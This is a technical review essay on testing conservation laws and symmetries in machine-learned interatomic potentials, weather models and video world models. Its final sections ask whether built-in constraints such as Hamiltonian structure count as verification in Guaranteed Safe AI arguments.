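In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) used energy conservation as a test that a model should pass before anyone relies on its error scores. They ran every simulation for 100 picoseconds without a thermostat, on systems unlike the training data.

- For crystals, they simulated 27 metals, each with one atom missing, at three temperatures. This gave 81 runs with steps of 5 femtoseconds.
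- For molecules, they simulated seven that were considerably larger than any in the training set, with steps of 1 femtosecond.

The step sizes are those that other researchers had used with quantum-mechanical forces. This matters because the test also measures how smooth the learned energy is. For the leapfrog integrator with step h, Fu and colleagues cite a bound on the energy change after time T:

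C h² + C_N h^N T.

The first term bounds an oscillation that doesn't grow with time, and the second bounds a drift that does. N is the number of bounded derivatives the energy function has, and C_N depends on their size. If a simulation is stable at a given step size with the true forces but not with the learned ones, the learned energy probably changes too sharply somewhere.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time in their own network, eSEN. An envelope function makes an atom's influence fade smoothly to zero at the cutoff distance, and radial functions encode the distances between atoms.

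| Version of eSEN | Energy test, metals | Energy test, molecules | Force error, crystals (meV/Å) | Force error, molecules (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | passed | passed | 43.96 | 6.36 |
| Direct forces | failed | failed | 43.62 | 10.98 |
| Limited number of neighbours | failed | failed | 44.11 | 6.52 |
| No envelope function | failed | failed | 44.69 | 6.33 |
| 512 radial functions instead of 10 | failed | passed | 48.29 | 5.40 |

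The version that predicts forces directly had the lowest force error in the table on crystals, but it failed to conserve energy. On molecules, the version without an envelope was slightly more accurate than the standard one but also failed to conserve energy. Computing part of the network on a grid of directions also made energy conservation worse, although a finer grid reduced the problem.

Passing the test matters for properties that depend on the curvature of the energy, such as how well a crystal conducts heat. In one comparison of models trained on the same data, a version of EquiformerV2 that predicts forces directly scored 0.815 out of 1 at identifying stable crystals, while MACE, which derives its forces from an energy, scored 0.669. But EquiformerV2's error in thermal conductivity was 1.68, against 0.65 for MACE and 0.34 for eSEN, on a scale where 2 is the worst possible. CHGNet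 also derives its forces from an energy, but it failed to conserve energy in simulation and had an error of 1.72.

Among models that passed the energy test, Fu and colleagues found a stronger correlation between errors on test data and errors in thermal conductivity and in the entropy of atomic vibrations. A developer could then use the ordinary test error, which is quick to measure, to choose among models that pass. The researchers compared existing models as well as variants of eSEN, but they designed both the test and the model that did best. The neighbour limit and the missing envelope, which made models fail the test, greatly affected thermal conductivity but had little effect on the simpler vibrational properties.

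A benchmark setting can also hide the problem in vibration tests. To compute vibrations, a program shifts atoms slightly and measures how the forces change. With shifts of 0.01 ångström, ORB's error in the highest vibration frequency was 309 kelvin (in the benchmark's units), compared with 21 for eSEN. With shifts of 0.2 ångström, ORB's error fell to 61. Fu and colleagues call this kind of improvement deceptive because direct-force models still get the pattern of individual vibrations wrong, which the average properties conceal.

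*ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) challenges the emphasis on design, reporting that energy conservation in its experiments depended mainly on whether training had converged, not on the form of the cutoff. The energy of a fully trained silicon model drifted by thousandths of a meV per atom per picosecond, while that of an insufficiently trained copy of the same network drifted more than a hundred times as much. The two findings are compatible if both design and training matter, since Fu and colleagues changed the design while keeping the training settings fixed, whereas the two silicon models differed only in training. An examiner therefore has to test each trained network, even when its architecture is conservative.

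### When are direct forces good enough?

A model used only to find the final resting positions of atoms may not need to conserve energy. Dramko, Zhu and colleagues argue this in *ADAPT* (2026), which describes a transformer for defects in silicon that predicts forces directly and uses a separate network for energies. They intend it for relaxing defect structures, often as a first stage before a quantum-mechanical calculation, and not for general molecular dynamics.

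On 100 test structures, ADAPT's force error was 0.0126 eV per ångström, 22 per cent lower than that of a MACE model retrained on the same data. Its relaxed structures were also closer to the correct ones, with an average distance score of 6.7 against 12.6 for MACE. Dramko and colleagues argue that conservation doesn't guarantee the right final structure, because a conservative model is consistent only with its own learned energy, which may be wrong. A Hamiltonian network likewise has a learned energy, Ĥ, that can differ from the true energy, H. The quantum-mechanical stage of this workflow can also correct remaining errors, whereas in a long simulation they accumulate.

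Direct forces are also useful in training. Fu and colleagues trained eSEN on direct forces for 60 passes through the data, then replaced its output and trained it on derived forces for another 40. It reached a lower validation loss in 40 per cent less time than a network trained on derived forces for all 100 passes. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) reports a similar switch for a transformer without a molecular graph. After fine-tuning on derived forces, the transformer conserved energy accurately, while a direct-force model's energy drifted.

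The speed advantage of direct forces may also shrink. In the preprint *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, Maeß, Werner and colleagues (2026) replace a stack of layers with one layer applied repeatedly until its output stops changing. Atoms barely move in one time step, so the previous step's result is a good starting point and one or two applications usually suffice. The model still derives forces from an energy, but needs two to five times less computation and memory. Because the program stops at a finite tolerance, the forces match the energy's gradient only approximately. Such a model therefore still needs an energy test.

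The strongest long-term argument for predicting forces directly is that more accurate models should violate conservation less, because their training forces are conservative. Bigi and colleagues expect some of the faults they found to become less severe as datasets and networks grow. But developers cannot teach conservation by adding transformed copies of the data, as they can with rotational symmetry, because conservation constrains the derivatives of the forces. Penalising λ during training would also take a lot of computation, unless developers estimated it from random samples.

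### How 64 current models compare

Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) provide preliminary evidence on this expectation in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, a preprint dated 2 October. They ran 64 pretrained models through 14 tests that don't require a correct answer from a quantum-mechanical calculation. In one test, they stretched a bond and compared the predicted force with the slope of the predicted energy. The score is e^(−d/s), where d is the average mismatch and s is a fixed scale, so a model with no mismatch scores 1.

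Eight of the 64 models predict forces directly, and none of them scored above 0.21. The other 56 scored between 0.50 and 1.00. Most models compute in single precision, so rounding accounts for part of the conservative models' shortfall.

The direct and conservative versions of ORB-v3 share most of their network, which allows a close comparison. The direct version scored 0.21 and the conservative one 0.82. After undoing the exponential, the direct version's mismatch is about eight times as large. Size alone seems to help little. The medium-sized direct version of eSEN scored 0.013 and the small one 0.006, so the medium version's mismatch is only about 15 per cent smaller. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and this test does not measure drift in a long simulation.

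Other tests in the set do not detect non-conservative forces. In one, the program runs a simulation forwards, reverses all velocities and checks whether the atoms return to their starting positions. The direct-force models scored at least 0.70, because the leapfrog method is reversible for any force that depends only on position.

The overall score is a geometric mean, so a single bad result can lower it sharply. The largest PET model in the comparison scored 0.997 on the bond test but 0.11 overall, mainly because it scored zero on rotation. Since PET's learned rotational symmetry had little effect on many measured properties, the separate scores are a better guide to a model's usefulness than the overall ranking. Hänseroth and Dreßler also don't rule out direct forces, and suggest they may be the better choice for fast screening or when combined with periodic corrections.

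### Global budgets in weather models

The atmosphere exchanges energy with space, land and ocean, so its total energy is not constant. A test has to compare the change in energy with the energy that flows in and out. Similarly, the change in the air's moisture should match evaporation minus rain. Only the mass of dry air should stay constant.

Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, checked all three budgets in a modified version of FuXi, a learned weather model that predicts six hours ahead per step. They write that most learned models for forecasts of this range have no physical constraints. They trained one version without constraints and one with four corrections after the network's output, applied in this order:

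1. Set negative amounts of water or rain to zero.
2. Rescale the moisture in the lower atmosphere so that the mass of dry air matches its initial value.
3. Rescale rainfall to balance the water budget.
4. Rescale air temperature to balance the energy budget.

The table gives the typical size of the imbalance in forecasts of up to 15 days.

| Budget | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
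| Dry air mass | 10¹⁴ kg | 80–95 per cent lower |
| Moisture | 10⁹ kg | 10 to 1,000 kg |
| Energy | 10¹⁶ W | 10⁹ W |

Without corrections, the dry-air imbalance is only about 0.002 per cent of the atmosphere's mass. The energy imbalance of 10¹⁶ watts is larger in relative terms, at about 20 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. FuXi may have inherited these imbalances from its training data, ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that doesn't strictly conserve mass and energy either. Its imbalances stayed at about the same level as those in ERA5. However, the mass of dry air in the forecasts systematically fell for three days and then rose until day 15, which did look like a fault of the model.

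The corrections also reduced errors in temperature, pressure and wind forecasts from about day 4, with larger gains at longer range. Rainfall forecasts improved most. The unconstrained model predicted drizzle over deserts and other dry regions, and its rain forecasts for the first two days scored about 20 per cent worse than those of a leading conventional model. The corrected version scored only slightly worse than the conventional model for three days and then 5 to 7 per cent better. Multiplying all rainfall by one number cannot by itself remove drizzle from a desert, so part of the gain probably came from training the network with the corrections in place.

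A global correction can leave local errors. Mass could disappear over one ocean and reappear over another without changing the total. The energy correction also relies on the model's own predictions of radiation and surface heating. If those are wrong, the program adjusts the temperature to match an incorrect energy budget. The evidence comes from one architecture on a coarse, one-degree grid.

Conservation matters more in climate simulations because they run for decades. An unexplained gain of one watt per square metre would warm the atmosphere by about 0.1 degrees in 15 days, but by about 3 degrees in a year if nothing removed the heat. Sha and colleagues credit the AI2 Climate Emulator, a learned model for decades-long simulations, with the first progress on physical constraints.

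## Do world models trained on video respect conservation laws?

A molecular simulator outputs forces and positions, which an examiner can put directly into a formula for energy or momentum. A world model trained on video outputs pixels or a hidden state, which is a list of numbers without a fixed physical meaning. The examiner first has to recover positions, speeds and masses from that output, and an error in this step can look like a violation of a conservation law.

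Suppose a ball moves 10 pixels per frame and a tracking program misplaces it by up to one pixel. The speed computed from two neighbouring frames can be wrong by 2 pixels per frame, or 20 per cent, and the kinetic energy by up to 44 per cent, even if the video is perfect. Measuring over ten frames reduces the speed error to 2 per cent, but a collision may happen within those ten frames. The camera may also move, the frame rate may be unclear, and a picture doesn't show an object's mass.

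### Relations that need no units

One solution is to test relations in which the unknown units cancel. A ball launched at 45 degrees with speed v under gravity g rises to a height of v²/4g and lands at a distance of v²/g, so its height is a quarter of its range whatever the speed, gravity or pixel size. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 tasks built on such relations, from collisions to melting ice. Eight video models generated a total of 1,280 videos from a starting image and a written description of each task. Software then tracks the objects and measures the deviation e from the expected relation. Most measurements are scored on a continuous scale rather than as pass or fail, using the formula 1/(1 + |e|/a), where a is a tolerance chosen in advance.

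*Principia*, a benchmark by Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), compares two objects in the same scene. If two balls fall from different heights, for example, the ratio of the heights must equal the square of the ratio of the falling times. The starting images come from real experiments, some with edited backgrounds. When two quantities F₁ and F₂ should be equal, the score is

1 − |F₁ − F₂|/(|F₁| + |F₂|).

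A 10 per cent mismatch scores 0.95 and a twofold mismatch scores 0.67. A video scores 0 if the objects don't move in roughly the right direction.

*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mostly compares generated motion with a reference video, measuring how well objects overlap with their reference positions and whether their paths and speeds match. The exception is a lever test, which a model passes if the lever ends in the state that the balance of torques implies.

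Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) test conservation laws most directly in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*. Their benchmark, CrashTwin, reconstructs the three-dimensional motion of two colliding cars. It divides the change in total momentum by the sum of the magnitudes of the cars' momenta before impact, and does a similar calculation for angular momentum. For kinetic energy, it counts only increases, because real crashes turn some of it into heat and damage. These measures have no pass mark either, and the ideal value is 0.

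| Benchmark and measure | Ideal value | Best model | Weakest model | Videos of correct motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, overall score | 100 | 57.8 | 18.8 | 97.5 (physics part only) |
| Thozhiyoor and colleagues, overall score | 1 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.88 to 1.00 by test |
| Chen and colleagues, momentum error | 0 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Chen and colleagues, energy gain | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
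| Mak and colleagues, correct lever states | 100% | 47.6% | 4.8% | 100% by definition |

Videos can look good and still score poorly on physics. All six generators in Principia scored about 0.8 on VBench, a widely used test of visual quality, but none scored above 0.42 on the physical relations. Larger models did better on some relations and worse on others.

### What goes into a score

Momentum conservation is among the weakest results. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, a red ball hits a stationary blue ball of equal mass, so their speeds after the collision should add up to the red ball's speed before it. The best model scored 26 out of 100, and 12 to 15 of those points came from a separate check that the video is coherent. The remaining points correspond to an average physics score of 13 to 17, which a momentum error of about 50 to 70 per cent would produce. Some of the shortfall may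 not reflect violations of momentum conservation, because a measurement that the software cannot complete usually also scores 0.

Even this task doesn't fully test the collision. If the red ball passed through the blue one without slowing, total momentum would be unchanged and the physics score would be perfect, unless the coherence check detected the fault. Principia's momentum test is weaker still, because it checks only which of two distances is greater, such as whether the ball released from higher up pushes its block further. The best generator scored 0.07 on this test, while the real recordings scored 1.00.

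Some high scores come from generous tolerances. All eight models scored between 93 and 99 on a task where liquid must settle at the same level in two connected tubes. The tolerance is at least the full height of the frame, so levels that differ by a tenth of the frame's height still score 0.91 or more on the main measure.

A model can also do well on some of Principia's tests by moving both objects identically. Identical motion is correct for two blocks of different mass on equal ramps. For a solid and a hollow cylinder rolling down equal ramps, the correct times differ by at most 15 per cent, so identical motion scores at least 0.93. Google's Omni got its two best scores (0.85 and 0.78) on these two ramp tests, but only 0.31 on two springs that should stretch by different amounts. This suggests that some of its success comes from copying one object's motion to the other.

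The lever results are close to guessing. No video model reached 50 per cent, which Mak and colleagues treat as the chance level. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/21, so the test probably contains only about 21 scenes, and a score of 10 out of 21 can't be distinguished from guessing. Comparisons with reference videos can also give a physically correct video a low score when more than one outcome is possible, because it may show a different outcome from the one that was filmed.

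Gao and colleagues tested their measurements on 480 animations that follow the expected relations exactly, and the animations scored 97.5 on average. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested theirs on real recordings, then simulated camera movements in them. Most scores barely changed, but a 10 per cent sideways pan cut the projectile score from 1.00 to 0.42. Both checks show that correct motion usually scores well when the objects are easy to track. Generated objects sometimes change shape or vanish, and Thozhiyoor and colleagues don't automatically separate these failures from violations of physics.

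### Measurement error in car crashes

CrashTwin measures most clearly how much error the reconstruction adds. Chen and colleagues computed each quantity twice for simulated crashes, first from the simulator's records and then from the video alone.

| Quantity | From the simulator's records | From the video |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum error | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Angular momentum error | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Energy gain | 0.00 | 0.21 |

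None of the simulated crashes gained energy, but the reconstruction gives an average gain of 21 per cent. The recovered speeds were wrong by about 4 metres per second, for simulated cars that drove at only 7 to 14 metres per second. For real crash videos, the masses are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues use another AI model to identify the type of vehicle from the picture, then use typical values for that type.

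The scores of the generated videos are well above this error, so measurement error alone probably doesn't explain them. But the benchmark assigns 1.0 to all three quantities whenever it detects no collision. A video in which the cars miss each other breaks no conservation law, yet it gets the same energy score as one in which the energy doubles. SkyReel, the weakest model, scores about 0.95 on all three quantities, most likely because few of its videos contained a detectable collision. The averages are therefore a poor estimate of how strongly the models violate momentum or energy conservation when cars do collide.

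Tyres also push against the road, so the momentum of two cars isn't exactly conserved. Chen and colleagues subtracted the largest change that friction could cause during the half-second around the impact. This lowered the best model's momentum error from 0.68 to 0.57 and left the ranking almost the same.

They then trained a smaller model, Cosmos-Predict2-2B, on crash videos with penalties for physical inconsistency. Its momentum error fell from 0.89 to 0.65 and its energy gain from 0.86 to 0.55. Part of this improvement may have occurred simply because more of the cars in its videos made contact.

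### Can another AI model judge the physics?

A simpler approach is to show the video to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, and ask whether the physics is right. This requires no tracking software or formula, but the model often misses violations. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested four of these models on real recordings and simulated videos, some of which were made to break a physical relation. Gemini 3 Flash classified 66 per cent correctly. The other three, including the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 50 and 55 per cent, about the same as random guessing. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 90 per cent on springs but only 47 per cent on rolling cylinders.

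Gao and colleagues compared both kinds of score with human ratings of the same videos, using 917 pairs. A method agreed with a human rater if it put the pair in the same order, or tied them when the rater did. Their measurements agreed with the rater on 52 per cent of pairs, and a vision-language judge agreed on 43 per cent. Two human raters agreed with each other on only 57 per cent, so human ratings are a rough standard for physical correctness.

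The benchmark still depends partly on a vision-language model as a judge. The model scores each video's coherence from 0 to 100, and if the score is below 80, the physics measurement counts as zero in the overall score. Only 57 per cent of videos in the ten hardest tasks passed this check. A low overall score can therefore come from low coherence scores as well as from measured violations.

### A conserved quantity in the hidden state

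Anyone with access to a world model's hidden state can look for a conservation law in it. A model encodes the law if some function of its hidden state matches the conserved quantity, and obeys the law if that quantity stays constant in the model's own rollouts. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, tested both on DreamerV3, a published world-model design. The paper is a small, single-author preprint that covers only one physical system.

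Bao trained three copies of the model on 204 short videos of a frictionless pendulum. The training data contained no angles, speeds or energies. A single frame doesn't show speed, so the model had to infer it from the sequence of frames. Bao then froze the weights and searched for a conserved quantity in four steps.

1. Reduce the hidden state to the 12 directions in which it varies most, which gives a shorter list of numbers z.
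2. Take as candidates all polynomials C(z) of degree 4 or less. These have 1,819 possible terms, not counting the constant.
3. Divide the average variance of C within a trajectory by its variance over all the data. This ratio is 0 for a perfectly conserved quantity and near 1 for one that varies as much within a trajectory as between trajectories. Standard linear algebra finds the polynomials with the smallest ratios.
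4. From the eight best candidates, build the combination for which the model's own one-step change in z is closest to B∇C, where B is an antisymmetric matrix, like J in Hamilton's equations.

The last step mainly made the results more similar across the three copies. The search never used the pendulum's true energy. When Bao compared C with that energy afterwards, the absolute correlation was between 0.967 and 0.975.

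A high correlation of this kind in one network does not show that the network has learned a law, because an untrained network can produce one too. Bao ran the same search on six copies with random weights and found correlations from 0.17 to 0.91. For a frictionless pendulum, energy is essentially the only quantity that is constant within a trajectory and differs between trajectories, so the search can find a function close to the energy in any hidden state that retains the angle and the speed. Training did make the result reliable across copies.

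A second control tested whether the search would find a conserved quantity in almost any data. It used three copies trained on a pendulum that loses 17 per cent of its energy in each swing, and the search found no conserved quantity in them. The best candidate varied about 2,400 times as much within a trajectory as the best candidate for the frictionless pendulum, and its correlation with energy was at most 0.09. This control is more convincing than the first because these copies differed from those trained on the frictionless pendulum only in the motion they were trained on.

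### Drift in imagined rollouts

In the tests so far, the model received a real frame at every step, which corrected its hidden state. In imagined rollouts, where it received no further frames, C began to drift. The model encoded something close to the energy, but its own predictions didn't obey the conservation law.

To test whether the drift harms the predictions, Bao corrected the hidden state after each step:

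z ← z − α (C(z) − C₀) ∇C/‖∇C‖².

C₀ is the value at the start of the rollout. The correction moves z along the gradient of C and removes approximately a fraction α of the drift. At the strongest setting, α = 0.4, the error in the predicted pixels over 50 steps fell by 2.9, 3.3 and 3.5 per cent in the three copies. As a control, Bao held constant 20 random polynomials of the same degree in each copy. In the median case, the error rose by 54 per cent.

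The third copy doesn't fit this account well. At the strongest setting, seven of the 20 random polynomials reduced its error, the best by 21.9 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for the recovered quantity. Over the whole range of α, three random polynomials did better than the recovered quantity. Bao doesn't know why. In the other two copies, no random polynomial did better. Bao also fitted C and tested the correction on the same 52 trajectories, so the improvement on new ones could be smaller.

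The small improvement is unsurprising because correcting C keeps the predicted pendulum near the right energy but doesn't fix timing errors, which a Hamiltonian network can also make. The correction also removes only part of the drift at each step. The experiment gives moderate evidence that the drift contributes to the error in two of the three copies, but little evidence that it is the main cause.

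### Predicting orbits without the force law

A network can also predict motion accurately without having learned the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. The transformer received coordinates rather than video, so it did not have to recover positions from pixels. It predicted the orbits very accurately. The researchers then trained it further on a small amount of data to output the gravitational force on a planet, and used a program to search for formulas that fit those outputs. The formulas did not resemble Newton's law, in which the force falls with the square of the distance, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

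This experiment tests only which new tasks the network learns easily, so its hidden state might still contain the force in a form that a little extra training doesn't bring out. But a network that used one force law for all its predictions should have needed few examples to output that force, and it should not have produced a different formula for each sample.

A reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), attributes the failure to design choices rather than to transformers in general. When the researchers had a transformer predict continuous coordinates and added noise to its inputs during training, it learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, they found representations of Newton's force inside it. A network given a long history can extend the curve the planet has already traced, but the last few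 positions cover too little of the curve for that, so the network has to work out how the velocity changes, which depends on the force.

The network that fits ellipses is the reverse of Bao's case. A planet that follows the right ellipse at the right speed keeps its energy and angular momentum constant, so accurate predictions would obey both laws even if the network never computed a force. The network would pass both an energy test on its rollouts and a comparison with recorded orbits. The missing force law would matter only if someone used the network for a different task, such as predicting how a spacecraft moves between two planets.

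## Do built-in constraints count as partial verification?

A short proof shows that a Hamiltonian network conserves its learned energy whatever its weights. No such proof covers a transformer that has learned to fit ellipses to orbits, even if its predictions conserve energy just as well. This difference matters in safety arguments that rely on a simulator, because proofs and comparisons with data support different claims.

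### Verification and validation

Verification means proving that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Validation means comparing a model with the world to find out whether it is right for its purpose. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, expresses verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?". It also counts qualitative justifications as verification, but a constraint that holds by construction can meet the stricter standard of proof.

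Engineers who certify simulations treat verification and validation separately. NASA-STD-7009B (2024), NASA's standard for models and simulations, has a section on each. According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a summary by the software firm Validas, the standard grades evidence from 0 to 4, and a simulation reaches the top grade for validation only if all its outputs compare well with data from the real system. The US Department of Defense's *Key Concepts of VV&A* (2001) adds accreditation and bases the whole assessment on the simulation's intended use, so a water simulator that is good enough for a film may not be good enough for designing a dam.

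The network for two masses on a free spring adds F to one momentum and subtracts it from the other. Proving that the total momentum never changes is verification against a one-sentence specification. Comparing the network's predictions with film of two real masses is validation. The proof does not show that F has the right size or that the real masses slide without friction.

### What Guaranteed Safe AI requires of a world model

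Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. They propose a family of approaches in which three components produce a quantitative guarantee.

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
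- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For a robot arm that works near people, the world model would predict the arm's motion for each command. The specification might limit the arm's speed whenever a person is within reach, and the verifier would have to show that the controller never lets the arm exceed that limit.

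The guarantee is only as good as the world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues set requirements for it. The model has to predict the consequences of any output in enough detail to express the specification. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, though it doesn't have to describe the whole world. Where feasible, it should be conservative, allowing more outcomes than can really happen. It should also represent its own uncertainty and the conditions under which it applies, and people should be able to audit it or monitor it in use.

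"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks ways of building a world model from Level 0 to Level 5, by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 is one formally verified as a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics, meaning a simplified model that allows every behavior the full physics allows.

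The scale has no separate level for a black box with one proved property. A Hamiltonian network most plausibly stays at Level 1, because its learned energy Ĥ is an uninterpreted function that nobody has derived from physics. However, components of the same system can be at different levels, so one may have a stronger guarantee than the others.

### What a proof covers that a test does not

Dalrymple and colleagues consider an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a safety driver having to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is weak evidence, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million failure-free miles. The result also applies only while conditions stay the same, and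 Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars.

A property proved from the architecture also holds for inputs that nobody thought to test. This is particularly useful when a planner uses the simulator. A planner compares many possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, which may look best only because the simulator made an error. If the simulator sometimes creates energy from nothing, the planner's search can lead to those cases. An architecture that rules out spurious energy gains prevents these errors.

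A developer who retrains the model has to repeat every test, but the proof still holds if the architecture is unchanged.

A built-in law is suitable for a component contract, which states what a component guarantees about its outputs whenever its inputs meet certain conditions. Engineers can then use the contracts to reason about a larger system without examining the inside of each component. For a simulator with antisymmetric forces, the contract could be that each step leaves total momentum unchanged, up to rounding, if no outside force acts. When port-Hamiltonian components are connected correctly, their contracts carry over to the joined system because the connection creates no energy.

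A contract can help prove that a system is safe. Suppose a mass on a frictionless spring has energy p²/2 + q²/2 = 0.5. Since q²/2 is never negative, p²/2 never exceeds 0.5, and the speed never exceeds 1. We can show this without computing a trajectory. If a motor drives the mass, p²/2 never exceeds 0.5 plus the energy the motor has supplied, by the same argument.

### Contracts for random predictions

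Many world models are probabilistic, so the same input can produce different outputs. Cornish (2024), in *Stochastic Neural Network Symmetrisation in Markov Categories*, defines equivariance for such components. Write k(·|x) for the probability distribution of the output when the input is x. The component is equivariant if, for every transformation g,

k(·|gx) = g·k(·|x).

Transforming the input must therefore transform the whole distribution of outputs the same way. Cornish illustrates this with a network that makes noisy estimates of where a banana is in a picture. When the picture rotates, the distribution of estimates must rotate with it, but an individual estimate need not match any estimate from the original picture.

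This definition works well as a contract. A chain of equivariant random components is equivariant if each component's output transforms in the same way as the next component's input. An examiner can check rotations and shifts separately, because a component that is equivariant under both is equivariant under every combination of them. A planner can also use the average prediction, which remains equivariant under rotations and shifts. Cornish proves that averaging preserves equivariance for every transformation that acts on the outputs as a linear map plus a shift.

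Conservation needs more care, because a random component can conserve a quantity on average without conserving it in any single run. Baez and Fong (2012), in *A Noether Theorem for Markov Processes*, give an example with three states in which a quantity O has the values 0, 1 and 2. A system that starts in the middle state jumps to either of the other two at equal rates and then stays there. The average of O remains 1, but if O is energy, half of all runs end with none and half with twice the original amount.

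Baez and Fong prove that a quantity O is conserved with certainty exactly when the averages of O and O² both stay constant from every starting distribution. If a run starts with O = c and these averages stay at c and c², the variance of O is c² − c² = 0, so O must stay at c. For a process with finitely many states, the condition holds exactly when no possible transition changes O. They also prove the two-average condition for processes that move in discrete steps, as most simulators do.

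A simulator can satisfy its constraints on average and still be badly wrong. Suppose it adds a random kick of size 0.01 to each particle's velocity at every step, with all directions equally likely. Rotating the scene rotates the distribution of kicks, so the simulator is equivariant in Cornish's sense, and total momentum is constant on average. But each kick adds 0.00005 to the average kinetic energy of a particle of mass 1, which comes to 0.5 after 10,000 steps. Giving opposite kicks to pairs of particles with equal mass would conserve momentum in every run, but the average energy would still rise.

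The randomly rotated molecular predictions of Langer and colleagues had a similar weakness. They were equivariant in distribution but did not conserve energy. A contract for a probabilistic component must therefore name the conserved quantity and say whether it is constant on average or in every run.

### A world in which nothing moves

A simulator that always returns its input as the next state is useless for planning, but it conserves every quantity computed from the state. It is also symplectic, and it is equivariant under every transformation, since f(gx) = gx = g·f(x). A Hamiltonian network whose Ĥ is the same in every state is one such simulator, because the gradient of Ĥ is zero and the predicted state never changes.

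They are also dangerous in a safety argument. Suppose a verifier uses this simulator as its world model to check that driving plans never make the car hit anything. The simulator predicts that the car never moves, so every plan passes, including one that would drive the real car into a wall.

A defender of built-in constraints can reply that every partial specification has trivial solutions. A program that does nothing never divides by zero, yet it is still worth proving that a flight controller never does. Requiring conservation also rules out some simulators, such as a network with spurious friction or explicit Euler applied to a spring. The defender is right that partial proofs are valuable, but something else has to rule out a simulator in which nothing moves, and in practice that is a comparison with data.

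Such a comparison must be demanding, because predicting no change can beat a trained network, as it did in some of Singh's long rollouts.

A guarantee that holds for all weights still holds after retraining. But it also holds for random weights, so it cannot show whether a simulator has been trained or what the training achieved.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael prove a general version of this point for relations that must be zero in every valid state, such as cos²θ + sin²θ − 1. A correct prediction always satisfies the relations, so a violation proves that the prediction is wrong. But if the relations leave more freedom than the system has in one step, some invalid predictions also satisfy all of them, including some arbitrarily close to the correct one. For instance, every angle satisfies the relation between sine and cosine, so checking it cannot show which angle is right. Checks on conserved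 quantities have the same limitation.

They also describe how to measure the gap by comparing the number of independent relations with the number of dimensions that must be fixed. Acrobot's simulator outputs six numbers. At a fixed energy, these satisfy three independent relations, which leaves three dimensions, the same number as the set of states the pendulum can occupy at that energy. Without the energy relation, the test also accepts states with the wrong energy. Even with all three, passing the test shows only that a prediction is a possible state, not that it is the next one.

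Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael can use algebra to decide exactly whether two sets of relations are equivalent, but this check cannot detect a wrong integrator or step size, because neither changes the relations. A simulator with either fault can satisfy the same relations as a correct one and still produce different motion.

### Three bodies and ten conserved quantities

Each independent conserved quantity removes one dimension of freedom. For the spring, this leaves only the timing open.

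Larger systems keep much more freedom. Three bodies that move through space under their mutual gravity have three position coordinates and three momenta each, which makes 18 dimensions. There are ten classical conserved quantities:

- the total energy
- three components of total momentum
- three components of total angular momentum
- three constants that fix where the centre of mass is on its straight path (these depend on the time as well as the state).

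The state of three bodies has 18 dimensions, and fixing all ten conserved quantities leaves eight. The true trajectory is a single curve within those eight dimensions, so a simulator can conserve all ten quantities exactly and still put the bodies in the wrong places. A thousand atoms in empty space have 6,000 dimensions and the same ten quantities, which leaves 5,990 dimensions unconstrained.

A simulator can satisfy conservation laws and symmetries and still have the wrong force law. Suppose a network has learned that attraction falls with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The force still comes from a potential that depends only on distances, so momentum, angular momentum and the learned energy all stay constant, and the network is exactly equivariant. But a planet moving slightly too slowly for a circular orbit would spiral into its star instead of following an ellipse.

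A conservation law's usefulness in a safety argument depends on whether the specification follows from it, which counting dimensions does not settle. For example, energy conservation implies a speed limit for a thousand masses joined by springs, but not for three stars treated as point masses. The energy of the spring system is a sum of terms that are never negative, so keeping the total constant limits every speed and every stretch. Gravitational energy has no lower limit for point masses, so two stars that come close enough can release any amount of energy and throw the third out at any speed.

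### The wrong energy or the wrong physics

The spring's speed limit also assumes that the conserved function is the real energy H, but a Hamiltonian network conserves only its learned Ĥ.

Because of this difference, a correct proof about the model can give false assurance about the real system. Suppose a network has learned a spring that is 10 per cent too soft, with Ĥ = p²/2 + 0.45q². If the mass starts at rest at q = 1, Ĥ stays at 0.45, so the predicted speed never exceeds √0.9, or about 0.95. A verifier can prove that the model's speed always stays below 0.97, but the real mass reaches a speed of 1, so the bound doesn't hold for the real spring.

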